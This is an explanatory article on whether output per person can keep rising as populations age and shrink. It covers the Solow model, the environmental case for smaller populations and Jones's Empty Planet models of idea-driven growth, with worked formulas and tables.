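# Economic growth without population growth

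## What population has to do with economic growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. An economy can produce more because it has more people or because each person produces more, and for the past two centuries most countries have had both. But world population growth peaked at over 2% a year in the 1960s and has slowed ever since, according to the Economics Observatory. More than two-thirds of humanity now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population constant. Fifty years ago, people commonly feared that food and raw materials would run short as the population grew. Economists now ask whether living standards can keep rising when the population stops growing or falls.

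### Total output and output per person

Total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted here for inflation. Output per person is total output divided by the whole population, children and pensioners included. Since the total is the number of people times the average, the growth rates add up:

growth of total output = growth of population + growth of output per person

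The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates and very nearly exact for yearly changes of a few per cent.

Suppose a country has 100 million people who each produce 40,000 dollars a year, for a total of 4 trillion dollars. If its population falls by 1% a year while output per person rises by 0.5%, total output shrinks by about 0.5% a year. After fifty years, the country has 60.5 million people who each produce about 51,300 dollars, for a total of 3.1 trillion. Total output is 22% lower, but output per person is 28% higher. The total matters to a finance ministry with old debts to service, while output per person is a closer guide to what a household has to live on.

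Forecasts for this century show the same split. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, ran a large simulation of the world economy twice, first with the United Nations' 2017 population projections and then with its lower 2024 projections. With the lower projections, world output in 2100 was 10% smaller and China's was 48% smaller. But output per worker grew at almost the same rate, and China's average wage in 2100 was 2% higher. However, the simulation sets the pace of technical progress in each region in advance, so a smaller population cannot slow that progress.

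A third measure, output per working-age adult, divides output by the number of people aged 15 to 64 or 20 to 64, depending on the definition. Output per person equals output per working-age adult times the working-age share of the population, so here too the growth rates add. Kearney and Pardue (2026), in *Demographic Headwinds*, report that the American working-age share fell from 60% in 2016 to 58% in 2024. That decline alone lowered growth in output per person by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. The choice of measure can change how well a country's economy appears to have done, and Japan since the 1990s is the usual example.

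### Ageing comes first, shrinking later

Low birth rates do two things to a population, decades apart. They age it, and then they shrink it.

When births fall, there are fewer children, so the working-age share of the population rises for a while. Economists call this the demographic dividend. Later the large older generations retire, smaller ones replace them at work, and the share falls. If women keep having the same low number of children, the mix of ages eventually stops changing. The working-age share is then constant at a lower level than before, and every age group shrinks at the same rate.

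So ageing slows the growth of output per person during a long transition and leaves its level lower afterwards, but it does not slow growth permanently. The Economics Observatory estimates that ageing will reduce this growth in advanced economies by 0.46 percentage points a year between 2024 and 2050, compared with keeping the age structure as it was in 2023. The transition is already well under way in the 63 countries and areas whose populations have peaked. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the share of their inhabitants aged 65 or over will rise from 17% in 2024 to 33% in 2054, and then more slowly to about 40% by 2100.

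Population decline has no such natural end. But it takes a long time to start, because a population that grew in the past contains many young adults, and their children keep the total rising even when each couple has few. Demographers call this momentum. Momentum accounts for 79% of the increase in world population that the United Nations expects by 2054. It also works in reverse. The UN projects that in countries whose populations have already peaked, the number of women of childbearing age will fall by a third between 2024 and 2054, so births would keep falling for a time even if family size recovered.

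### From children per woman to a rate of decline

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates held all her life. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's birth rates for women in each childbearing age group. Kearney and Pardue report that the American rate fell from 2.12 in 2007 to 1.63 in 2024. The rate can differ from the number of children women actually end up having. If many women put off having children for a few years, it dips and later recovers, though each woman may have as many children as she would have had anyway.

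A fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman keeps a population constant. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a woman needs to have 2.05 children on average to have one daughter. A few daughters die before they can become mothers, which raises the figure to about 2.06 in a rich country.

The same reasoning turns any fertility rate into a rate of decline. Divide the rate by 2.06 to get the size of each generation relative to its parents'. At 1.56 children per woman, close to the recent American and western European figures, that is 0.76. A generation lasts about 30 years, so the yearly rate of decline, written η, is

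η = ln(2.06 ÷ fertility rate) ÷ 30

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1.56 this gives 0.9% a year. For 0.75, roughly the South Korean rate, it gives 3.4%.

| Children per woman | Each generation relative to its parents' | Decline per year | Years to halve | Population left after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 76% | 0.9% | 75 | 40% |
| 1.40 | 68% | 1.3% | 54 | 28% |
| 1.02 (China, 2020–25) | 50% | 2.3% | 30 | 10% |
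| 0.75 | 36% | 3.4% | 21 | 3% |

The table assumes no migration, unchanged lifespans and an age mix that has already settled, so it shows where a country is heading in the long run, not what will happen next year. Small differences in family size have large effects over a century. At 1.56 children per woman, a population shrinks to two-fifths of its original size, while at 0.75 it shrinks to about one-thirtieth.

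### What demographers expect

The United Nations' 2024 projections show world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084, then falling slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. It projects that by 2100 China will lose 786 million people, more than half of its 1.42 billion, and South Korea's population will fall 57%, from 51.7 million to 22.0 million. It projects that the US population will grow by 22% over the same period, but only because it assumes high immigration. The Congressional Budget Office expects US population growth to stop in 2056.

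South Korea's population is projected to fall by an average of 1.1% a year, far less than the 3.4% in the table. Population momentum, longer lives and migration explain part of the gap, and the UN also assumes that births will partly recover. If they do not, the decline will speed up towards 3.4% a year as today's small generations reach the age of parenthood.

The latest birth counts show little sign of a general recovery. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Singapore's fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, and that births in Japan fell for the tenth straight year. South Korea's rate has risen two years in a row, to about 0.8.

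Some researchers therefore expect the world's population to peak much sooner. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) judge that global fertility is probably already below replacement, which the UN does not expect until the 2040s. According to Aris, they put the peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Part of the difference comes from the replacement threshold, which is about 2.2 children per woman for the world as a whole, not 2.1, because more girls die young in poor countries. Another part comes from birth counts, since recent data from 37 countries show 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

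The assumed recovery is also in dispute. The United Nations projects that fertility in countries past their peak will rise slowly to 1.4 by 2100. It bases this on 39 countries where the yearly rate fell below two and then rose for a decade or more. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked instead at how many children women had over their whole lives, and found that this number has not recovered where it has fallen low. Both observations can be true, since the yearly rate rises again when women who delayed having children have them. But lifetime births determine the size of the next generation, so they are the better guide to the long run.

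That dispute hardly affects the date of the peak, because the assumed recovery adds only a quarter of a child per woman by 2100 and applies to countries that are shrinking anyway. The date depends on the countries still growing, and fertility in some of them has been lower than the UN expected. The UN projects that Colombia and Iran will have some of the largest population increases to 2054 among countries that will peak within thirty years. Pielke (2025), in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, cites fertility rates of 1.06 for Colombia and 1.44 for Iran. A peak well before 2084 therefore looks likely, but 2056 is much less certain. The 37 countries with the shortfall account for only about an eighth of the world's births, and many of the fastest-growing countries have patchy records. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick themselves write that they do not know whether fertility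 will recover.

### What makes output per person grow

Apart from how many people work and for how long, economists trace output per person to two things, capital and technology.

Capital means machines, buildings, roads and other durable things that people make to produce more. Each addition raises output by less than the one before. A second screen, for example, helps an office worker less than the first did. In the United States the owners of capital receive about a third of all income. On the usual assumptions, this means that 1% more capital, with the same workers and know-how, adds about a third of 1% to output. If the workforce instead shrinks by 1% and the capital stays, output falls by only about two-thirds of 1%, so output per worker rises. A rise in capital per worker, called capital deepening, can also result from saving by an ageing population. As capital per worker rises, each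 further machine becomes less profitable. In the baseline simulation by Benzell and colleagues, the yearly return on capital drops from 5.9% in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100.

Economists attribute growth that changes in capital and labour don't explain to total factor productivity, or TFP. If a country has 1% more workers and 1% more capital but produces 2% more, TFP has risen by 1%. TFP is the usual measure of technology, but an imperfect one, because better management and errors in the statistics can also raise it.

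Most lasting growth in TFP comes from ideas. Economists call ideas nonrival because everyone can use the same idea at once without leaving less of it for others. A country with twice as many bakers needs twice as many ovens to keep each baker as productive, but all the bakers can use the same recipes. What each person can produce therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person.

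Economic growth is by definition the sum of population growth and growth in output per person, but this does not show that the two are independent. If ideas come from people, fewer people may mean fewer new ideas and slower growth in output per person. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to a population that shrinks forever and found that its living standards approach a ceiling.

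Economists and others hold five main views on how population affects economic growth. The first is that capital and technology are enough to keep output per person rising. The second, held by Jones and his followers, is that technology depends on new ideas, which come from people. The third is that a shortage of workers will push firms to invent and buy labour-saving machines. The fourth is that AI will do the work of the missing people, including research. The fifth and most pessimistic is that firms with fewer customers will invest too little to keep everyone employed. They disagree about whether research can keep growing when the population does not, how much human work machines can take over and how soon, and whether a country with a shrinking population will find a use for its savings.

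## The case that output per person does not need more people

Economists who expect living standards to keep rising in a shrinking population usually start from Robert Solow's 1956 model. In this model, a larger population makes an economy bigger without making anyone richer, and a smaller population leaves each worker with more capital.

### How the model works

People in the model save a constant share s of output and invest it in new capital. A constant share δ of existing capital wears out each year, which economists call depreciation. The number of workers grows at a rate n, which is negative when the population shrinks. Everyone works, so output per worker and output per person are the same.

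Some investment only keeps workers as well equipped as they were. Suppose that 100 workers use 100 machines and that five machines wear out each year. If the workforce is constant, the country must build five machines a year to keep one for every worker. If the workforce grows by 1%, it must build six, because the newcomer needs one too. If the workforce shrinks by 1%, four are enough. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Population Growth*, gives the same reasoning as an equation for the yearly change in capital per worker, k:

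Δk = s·f(k) − (δ + n)k

Here f(k) is output per worker, so s·f(k) is new investment per worker. The term (δ + n)k is break-even investment, the amount that keeps k constant. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so as k rises, new investment grows more slowly than break-even investment. Eventually the two are equal and k stops changing, which economists call a steady state. Without technical progress, output per worker then stops growing too.

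Technical progress keeps it growing. Suppose that better technology makes each worker more productive at a rate g. If α is capital's share of income, then

growth of total output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × (n + g)

In the steady state, capital and total output grow at the same rate, and the equation holds only if that rate is n + g. Subtracting population growth, n, gives a growth rate of g for output per person, whatever the value of n. If g is 1.5%, total output grows by 2.5% a year in a country whose population grows by 1%, and by 0.5% a year in a country whose population shrinks by 1%. Output per person grows by 1.5% a year in both.

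### A one-time gain from capital

Population growth does affect the level of output per person. In the steady state, that level is proportional to

(s ÷ (n + g + δ))^(α ÷ (1 − α))

The fraction s ÷ (n + g + δ) is the size of the capital stock in years of output. With a saving rate (s) of 24%, technical progress (g) of 1.5% and depreciation (δ) of 5%, the capital stock is worth 0.24 ÷ 0.075 = 3.2 years of output if population growth (n) is 1%, and 0.24 ÷ 0.055 = 4.36 years if the population declines by 1%. This increase, called capital deepening, makes the fraction 1.36 times as large. A capital share of one-third makes the exponent on the fraction one-half, and the square root of 1.36 is 1.17, so output per person ends up about 17% higher.

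| Population growth per year | Capital, in years of output | Output per person, compared with a constant population | Yearly return on capital | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 3.2 | −7% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| −1% | 4.4 | +9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| −2.3% (China's birth rate) | 5.7 | +24% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| −3.4% (South Korea's birth rate) | 7.7 | +45% | −0.7% | 1.5% |

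This is a one-time gain that arrives slowly. If population growth dropped overnight from +1% to −1%, output per person would grow by about 2.2% in the first year instead of 1.5%. After 19 years, the ratio of capital to output would be halfway to its new level, and output per person would be growing at just under 1.8%. Its growth would then fall gradually back to 1.5%.

Real countries would probably gain less than the table shows. Low birth rates reduce the share of people who work, which the model leaves out. If 60% of a country's people are of working age, a fall to about 51% would cancel the whole 17% gain. The model also holds the saving rate constant while the return on capital drops. At South Korea's birth rate the return falls below zero, and few households would keep saving a quarter of their income at a loss.

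### AIDS in South Africa

Young (2004), in *The Gift of the Dying*, simulated the South African economy with and without the AIDS epidemic. The epidemic orphans children, who then get less schooling, but Young estimated that it also sharply lowers births, which leaves later workers with more capital each. Young deliberately assumed a severe loss of schooling, with orphans born after 2005 getting only a fifth of the normal years of education. Even so, in the simulation, wages for a given level of skill were 11% higher by 2040 than without the epidemic, and output per person stayed higher for about fifty years. By saving more during those decades, the country could have raised its standard of living permanently by 5.6%. Young called the epidemic a humanitarian disaster, and the figures cover only the survivors.

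The result depends on the fall in births. When Young removed it, living standards fell by 3%. *HIV and Fertility in Africa* (Juhn, Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan, 2008) used better data, from surveys that linked women's births to their HIV test results. Infected women had fewer children, but the local infection rate made no significant difference to births among uninfected women. *HIV and Fertility Revisited* (Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan, 2010) found that Young's estimate apparently came from entering an infection rate of zero for every year before 1990, for which no HIV data exist. In the South African data for 1990 to 1998 alone, higher infection was associated with more births, and Young's model then left future generations worse off. Fewer births would still raise capital per worker, but the epidemic is not good evidence that this has happened.

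### When people vanish faster than machines

A few economists have found that capital alone can raise living standards forever if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. A country that built nothing new would lose only 5% of its capital a year, so if its population fell by more than 5% a year, capital per person would grow without limit.

Christiaans (2011), in *Semi-endogenous growth when population is decreasing*, worked out what follows in Solow's model without technical progress. As long as the population's rate of decline, η, is below δ, output per person does not grow in the long run. Above that threshold it grows at

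α(η − δ)

If a population shrank by 8% a year, output per person would therefore grow by 1% a year, though the population would halve every nine years.

Sasaki and Hoshida (2017), in *The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, found similar growth in a model that includes research. As the population falls, the share of workers in research drops to zero and technical progress fades out, yet output per person keeps growing. Jones replied that they had assumed that capital never wears out. If the depreciation rate, δ, is zero, any rate of population decline exceeds it. Jones pointed out that capital actually depreciates by 3% to 5% or more a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% or less.

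Birth rates would have to be extremely low to close that gap. A population decline of 5% a year requires fewer than half a child per woman. South Korea's birth rate implies a decline of 3.4% a year, slightly above the lowest of Jones's depreciation rates. But technical progress raises the threshold, because the population must then shrink faster than depreciation and technical progress combined, as Daitoh (2020) notes in *Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models*. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, the population must shrink by at least 4.5% a year.

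Daitoh tried to lower the threshold to an attainable level by including the cost of raising children, reasoning that a country with fewer children can invest more. This lowers the threshold, but it falls from 5% to 1% only if raising a child costs four times the capital that an average person works with, or more than 15 years of average output. Daitoh also applies the cost to the net change in population, so in the model a shrinking country recovers that cost for each person its population falls by, even though it still has children to raise.

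Even unlimited capital per person might not produce unlimited output, since one driver gains little from a tenth lorry. Jones cites Sasaki's result that growth in output per person again depends only on technical progress if machines are poor substitutes for workers.

Christiaans's main finding is less favourable to shrinking populations. Solow assumed that twice as many workers with twice as much capital produce exactly twice as much. If firms also learn from one another's investments, doubling both workers and capital more than doubles output, and a shrinking economy loses some of that benefit. Suppose this learning means that 1% more capital raises output by 0.43% instead of 0.33%. By Christiaans's formulas, a population decline of 1% a year then lowers output per person by about 0.18% a year, indefinitely. If the population is shrinking, output per person grows only when the decline exceeds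 6.5% a year. So Solow's reassuring result holds only if a larger economy has no advantage over a smaller one.

### Land, resources and room to live

Solow's model also leaves out land, minerals and clean air. People cannot make more of these, so a smaller population has more of them per head. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a growing population would strain a limited supply of food.

In *Aging Human Populations*, Götmark, Cafaro and O'Sullivan make a broad modern case for fewer people. Part of it concerns break-even investment, because a growing country has to keep building roads and schools for newcomers. They argue that this costs far more than population growth saves by slowing the ageing of society. When families are small, each child inherits more, and parents and schools can spend more on each child. Slower growth also makes homes in crowded cities more affordable and shortens commutes.

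Götmark and colleagues' most important argument is that a smaller population is better for the environment, because it uses less water and energy and leaves more room for other species. In the Vosges mountains of France, for instance, forest has grown back on abandoned farmland. They also cite an estimate that slower population growth could provide 16% to 29% of the emission cuts needed by 2050 to keep warming below 2°C, and 37% to 41% by the end of the century. Japan could have 18 million fewer people by 2050, which they expect to bring lower emissions and "quite possibly more enjoyable lives".

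Output per person leaves out many of these benefits, such as a shorter commute or a surviving species. People who value them have a reason to welcome a smaller population even if it is no richer. Economists have tried to measure whether more resources per head would also make people richer.

### Weighing resources against ideas

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) compares two worlds whose populations settle at different sizes. The larger population has fewer natural resources per person but more people to come up with ideas.

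One way to measure the importance of natural resources is by the income their owners receive, which in a competitive market reflects what the resources add to output. If farmland were so scarce that people went hungry, people would spend most of their income on food, and much of that money would go to landowners. But the owners of farmland, pasture, timber, minerals and fuels receive only about 3% of world income, so 1% more of all these resources would raise output by about 0.03%.

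For ideas they relied on earlier estimates of λ ÷ β, where λ measures the returns to research effort and β how fast ideas get harder to find. The estimates range from 0.2 to 0.5, and Eden and Kuruc use about 0.3. Leaving aside any change in capital per worker, the percentage change in output per person for a 1% larger population is then

λ ÷ β − resource share ≈ 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.27

At these values, a world with half as many people would gain about 2% in output per person from having more resources per person and lose about 19% from having fewer ideas. The size of the loss depends on how ideas are produced, which economists dispute, but the gain is small either way.

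Resources could matter more in future if they became scarcer and people found no substitutes. But over the past half-century, world population has doubled and the stock of machines and buildings has grown even faster, with no lasting rise in resource owners' share of income. Eden and Kuruc infer that substitutes have been fairly easy to find. Resources would have to take about 30% of world income, ten times their present share, to outweigh the effect of ideas. Even if the world had to halve its use of resources, their share would rise that far only if substitutes were much harder to find than the record suggests.

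*The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) uses a slightly larger share and estimates that a 1% fall in world population would raise output per person by 0.05% by leaving more natural resources for each person. Halving the world's population would add about 3.5%, or a little over two years of growth at 1.5%. The gain would be smaller in the United States, where less than 1% of income goes to the owners of natural resources, and larger in poor countries that depend on farming.

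Income shares are a good measure only of things that have owners and prices. Nobody earns an income from clean air or from the rainfall that a forest sustains. Eden and Kuruc consider such benefits, but they assume that the amount people take from nature in the long run does not depend on population size, which Götmark and colleagues would reject. The 3% figure also leaves out the land under cities, so it does not show whether a smaller population would have cheaper homes.

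### Why population changes too slowly to affect the climate much

The climate is the best-studied of these unpriced benefits. Warming depends on all the greenhouse gas that has built up in the air, not on the emissions of a single year. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2023), in *Is Less Really More?*, show what this means for population with a short formula. If emissions per person fall at a rate d and the population grows at a rate n, all future emissions add up to

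today's yearly emissions ÷ (d − n)

If emissions per person fall by 4% a year, a constant population will emit another 25 years' worth of today's emissions, and one that shrinks by 0.5% a year will emit about 22 years' worth. The shrinking population therefore cuts future emissions by 11%. It cuts total past and future emissions by less, because past emissions are already in the air.

Budolfson and colleagues then ran a full simulation based on a widely used model of the climate and the economy. They compared the expected population decline with a future in which birth rates rise immediately and stay higher. The larger population made the world only 0.05°C warmer in 2200, even though they assumed slow cuts in emissions and more than 4°C of warming. Kuruc describes a later version in which every country with a birth rate below replacement returns to replacement immediately. World population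 is 17% larger in 2100, but the extra warming by 2200 is still under 0.1°C. The extra warming reaches a third of a degree only in futures where the world warms by 6°C anyway.

These results look hard to reconcile with the large percentages that Götmark and colleagues cite. Part of the gap comes from comparing yearly emissions with the accumulated total. Budolfson and colleagues discuss a similar estimate, a 35% cut in yearly emissions by 2100, and argue that it can be correct but misleading, because yearly emissions may be small by then. The figures for 2050 have another problem. About three-quarters of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 have already been born, so a 10% drop in births from now on would make the population that year only 2.5% smaller. Lower birth rates would therefore do little to limit climate change. This argument does not apply to wildlife, because a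 smaller population can leave land to other species whenever the decline comes.

A larger population might eventually help the climate. If people learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, clearing up past emissions will cost the same whatever the size of the population, so with more taxpayers each would pay less. In the simulation, though, higher birth rates reduce output per person for the first few decades, because children cost money long before they start work.

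### Technical progress from outside the model

Solow's model does not explain technical progress. The 1.5% rate in the table is an assumption, and it is the same in every row because the model does not link the number of people to the pace of invention.

This is a reasonable simplification for a single country because ideas cross borders. As Jones notes, a country's living standards depend in the long run on the population of all the countries that produce ideas. Japan can keep using inventions from elsewhere as its population shrinks, but the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas. The 17% gain from extra capital is worth about ten years of growth at 1.5%. If technical progress slowed to 1% a year because fewer people were looking for ideas, the loss would exceed that gain within three or four decades and would keep growing.

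## If ideas come from people, a shrinking population ends growth

In the 1980s and 1990s, economists built models in which technical progress comes from people looking for new ideas. In most of these models, a larger population makes faster progress. The economists assumed that the population was constant or growing. Jones worked out that in the same models, a shrinking population puts a ceiling on living standards. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book on falling birth rates by Bricker and Ibbitson.

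### Why the number of people matters

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, used the example of a firm that makes disk drives to show why it matters that ideas are nonrival. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. It then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If its engineers had spent 20,000 hours on the design, they might have come up with a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would produce three times as much storage as the original one. Doubling all the inputs, including the engineering time, therefore more than doubles output.

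Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer* that a larger population builds more computers but also has more workers who need them, so nobody is better equipped. A larger population also finds more ideas, such as the code for the first spreadsheet, and these make everyone more productive.

In Romer's model, growth depends on the number of skilled people, and adding unskilled workers does not change it. So even for China or India, a large population is no substitute for trade with countries that have many skilled people. Two identical countries would both grow faster as a single economy than in isolation, because each could draw on twice as much skill. Jones's models are simpler and use only the number of people.

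### A million years of population growth

Over a few decades, the effect of population on invention is hard to separate from the effects of schools, laws and wealth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, looked at a million years instead. He assumed that for most of this time technology limited the population, so a better way of growing food led to more people, not richer ones. He also assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Together, these assumptions imply that the population should grow faster as it gets larger.

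Estimates of world population roughly fit this pattern. Between 10,000 BC and the year 1, the population rose from about 4 million to 170 million, or by 0.04% a year on average. It then grew by 0.07% a year until 1600. The rate was 0.8% by 1900, when there were 1.6 billion people, and 2% in the 1960s, when there were over 3 billion. Population growth then slowed as people became richer and had smaller families, which Kremer's fuller model allows for.

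This pattern could also have arisen if technology sped up for some other reason and population followed, so Kremer also compared regions that lost contact around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land between them. If people are the source of ideas, the largest regions should have advanced the most, and they did. In about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, which had farming and cities, had 0.4 people per square kilometre, and Australia, where people were hunter-gatherers, had 0.03. Tasmania, smaller still, lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

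If size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. Kremer's evidence makes it likely that more people meant more ideas over thousands of years, but it is less informative about the size of the effect today. Kremer also found that the record fits both a model in which ideas get harder to find and one in which they do not, and which model is right matters a great deal for future growth.

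### If ideas do not get harder to find

Jones's first model contains only people and ideas:

output per person = A^σ

growth rate of A = αN

Here A is the stock of ideas, σ is the effect of ideas on output, N is the population, and α is how good people are at finding ideas (in Solow's model, α was capital's share of income). Everyone both works and invents.

Economists call this a fully endogenous growth model. A constant population makes ideas grow at a constant rate, so output per person can grow by, say, 1% a year for ever. But if the population shrinks at a rate η, the growth rate shrinks at the same rate. With growth of 1% today and a population decline of 1% a year, growth is down to 0.37% after a century and 0.14% after two. Output per person never stops rising, but the gains become small so quickly that they add up to a limited total. As a multiple of today's level, the ceiling is

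exp(g ÷ η)

where g is today's growth rate of output per person and exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If g and η are both 1%, output per person approaches 2.7 times today's level.

The ceiling exists because only a limited number of people will ever live. Suppose each person does one year of thinking a year. A constant population does the same amount every year forever. But if the population shrinks by 1% a year, all the thinking people do from now on adds up to 100 times this year's amount, so that population can never get beyond the level a constant population would reach in 100 years. A population that shrinks by 0.5% a year has 200 years' worth of thinking left, which raises the ceiling to 7.4 times today's level.

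### If ideas get harder to find

In Jones's second model, each discovery makes the next one harder:

growth rate of A = αN^λ A^(−β)

As before, λ measures the returns to research effort and β how fast ideas get harder to find. If people duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. If λ is 1 and β is 3, for example, then after every 1% improvement in technology it takes about 3% more people to keep up the same pace. Steady growth therefore needs a growing population, and economists call the model semi-endogenous. If the population grows at a rate n, output per person eventually grows at

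γn, where γ = λσ ÷ β

Jones sets σ to 1, so γ is one-third when λ is 1 and β is 3. Population growth of 1% a year then supports growth in output per person of only 0.33% a year. US output per person has grown much faster than that for decades. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes the difference to better education, better use of people's talents and more research worldwide, and thinks growth could slow markedly.

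When the population shrinks in this model, fewer people look for ideas and each idea takes more work. The ceiling, again as a multiple of today's level, is

(1 + g ÷ (γη))^(γ ÷ λ)

Jones takes two pairs of values from case studies of research productivity, λ = 1 with β = 3 and λ = 0.75 with β = 2. If g and η are both 1%, the ceiling is 59% above today's level with the first pair and 91% above it with the second, compared with 170% if ideas do not get harder to find. By Jones's formulas, technology gets halfway to its ceiling in 49 to 73 years. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, the ceiling is 91% to 152% above today's level, and getting halfway takes 85 to 133 years. If the whole world had South Korea's birth rate, so that population shrank by 3.4% a year, output per person could rise by only 23% to 34%.

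With a constant population, output per person keeps rising without limit, even if ideas get harder to find. If λ and σ are 1, output per person after t years is (1 + βgt)^(1 ÷ β) times today's level, where g is today's growth rate. With a β of 3 and growth of 1% today, output per person is 59% above today's level after 100 years, and growth has fallen to 0.25% a year. Output per person takes 233 years to double and about 870 years to triple.

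| Population | Output per person after 100 years | Growth of output per person by then | Output per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | +83% | 0.44% a year | Grows by 0.33% a year for ever |
| Constant | +59% | 0.25% a year | Rises without limit, ever more slowly |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | +43% | 0.13% a year | Never gets past +59% |

The table uses a λ of 1, a β of 3 and growth of 1% today. With these values, ideas getting harder to find slows growth more over the next century than population decline does. Growth drops by three-quarters even if the population stays constant. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, output per person is 10% lower after a century than with a constant population. The gap widens to 20% after two centuries and 37% after five. Population decline reduces total output much sooner. After a century, the population is 37% of today's and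 total output is 48% below today's level, although each person produces 43% more.

### A small population can still grow richer

The Empty Planet result requires a population that shrinks forever. In Jones's models, even a small population keeps finding ideas if its size stays constant. In Eden and Kuruc's comparison, the smaller population is poorer but does not stagnate.

Suppose that the population shrinks by 1% a year for 69 years and then stays at half its present size. With the values in the table, output per person is about 36% above today's level when the decline ends. About a century later it passes 59%, the ceiling it would never reach if the population kept shrinking, and it continues to rise. The ceiling therefore matters only if birth rates stay below replacement for many generations.

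In Romer's model, skilled people must choose between research and other work. If there are too few of them, research is unprofitable and growth can stop altogether. Jones avoids this result by assuming that people come up with ideas as they work.

### Can education make up for numbers?

A shrinking population might keep producing ideas if its members became better at finding them. Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022), in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, added people's skills to Jones's models and found that growth can then continue forever.

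Their basic model gets this result partly from the odd assumption that when the population falls by 1%, each remaining person's skills rise by an extra 1%, so total skill does not fall. But as Romer pointed out, a person's skills are lost when that person dies. The assumption would be reasonable for machines, which the survivors can share out.

Boikos and colleagues then tried the more realistic assumption that a smaller population helps only because children learn a little more in smaller classes. They cite research in which cutting a class from 25 pupils to 15 raises achievement by just 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. When they fitted this version to data, technology stopped improving in the long run, as Jones had found. Output per person still grew, but only because they assumed that skills keep growing with each generation without limit.

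Jones considers that assumption implausible. If every generation spends 16 years in education, steady growth in skills requires those years to make each generation more capable than the last by the same percentage, forever. Children start without knowledge, so a year of education would have to become more and more valuable, and Jones notes that studies of individual workers have not found this. A given amount of schooling seems more likely to bring people to a high but constant level of skill. Better education could then raise that level, but skill would still have a limit.

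### Two possible futures

Jones's formulas treat the birth rate as given, but Jones also built a model in which people choose how many children to have. Parents in this model enjoy having children and consider the time that raising them takes, but not the ideas those children may later give to everyone else. So they have fewer children than would be best for society. In Jones's example, people spend an eighth of their time raising and educating children, and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, which corresponds to about 1.8 children per woman.

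Jones then calculated the best birth rate for a generation that cares about its descendants and counts the value of their ideas. At this rate, people would spend 46% of their time on children. The population would grow by 1.16% a year, which takes about 2.9 children per woman, and output per person would grow by 0.43% a year forever. Jones calls this outcome the Expanding Cosmos.

The best policy leads there only if society adopts it in time. If society waits until technology is improving by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy ends in stagnation. By Jones's equations, a world that starts with growth of 1% a year and a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year takes about 240 years to reach that point. By then there are few people and a huge stock of ideas, so another child's ideas add very little. The best birth rate therefore falls until it too is below replacement, and output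 per person can then rise by only another 31%.

In an interview for *Baby Bust* (Gilson 2022), Jones said that a policy to raise birth rates does not work if governments wait too long. Even then, if people chose to have larger families for long enough, the population and output per person would grow again. But in the model, the benefits would come too late to justify the burden on people already alive, even counting their descendants.

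The 240-year figure depends heavily on how much people value extra income and future generations, so it should not be taken as a deadline. In one variant, Jones assumed that extra income loses its value faster as people get richer. The Expanding Cosmos then disappeared even for a society that acted at once, unless ideas mattered far more than the case studies suggest. The model also assumes that a government can raise births as much as it likes, but Geruso and Spears report that no policy has ever led to a lasting rise in birth rates to above replacement. In the United States and Sweden, even women who win a lottery jackpot do not have much larger families than women who play and lose.

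### What could prove the result wrong or make it worse

Jones does not offer the Empty Planet result as a forecast. Artificial intelligence might find enough new ideas to keep living standards rising. Medicine might reduce death rates enough for the population to grow despite low birth rates. Groups with large families might also become a larger share of humanity. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If even one such group kept its high birth rate for ever, it would eventually outnumber everyone else and the world's population would grow again. A permanent decline therefore requires the descendants of these groups to start having small families too.

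Jones told Gilson that living standards in the model stagnate but never fall, and that the slowdown is "not right around the corner". The model assumes that people never lose knowledge. If knowledge instead decays at a constant rate, Jones notes, living standards eventually fall as the population shrinks.

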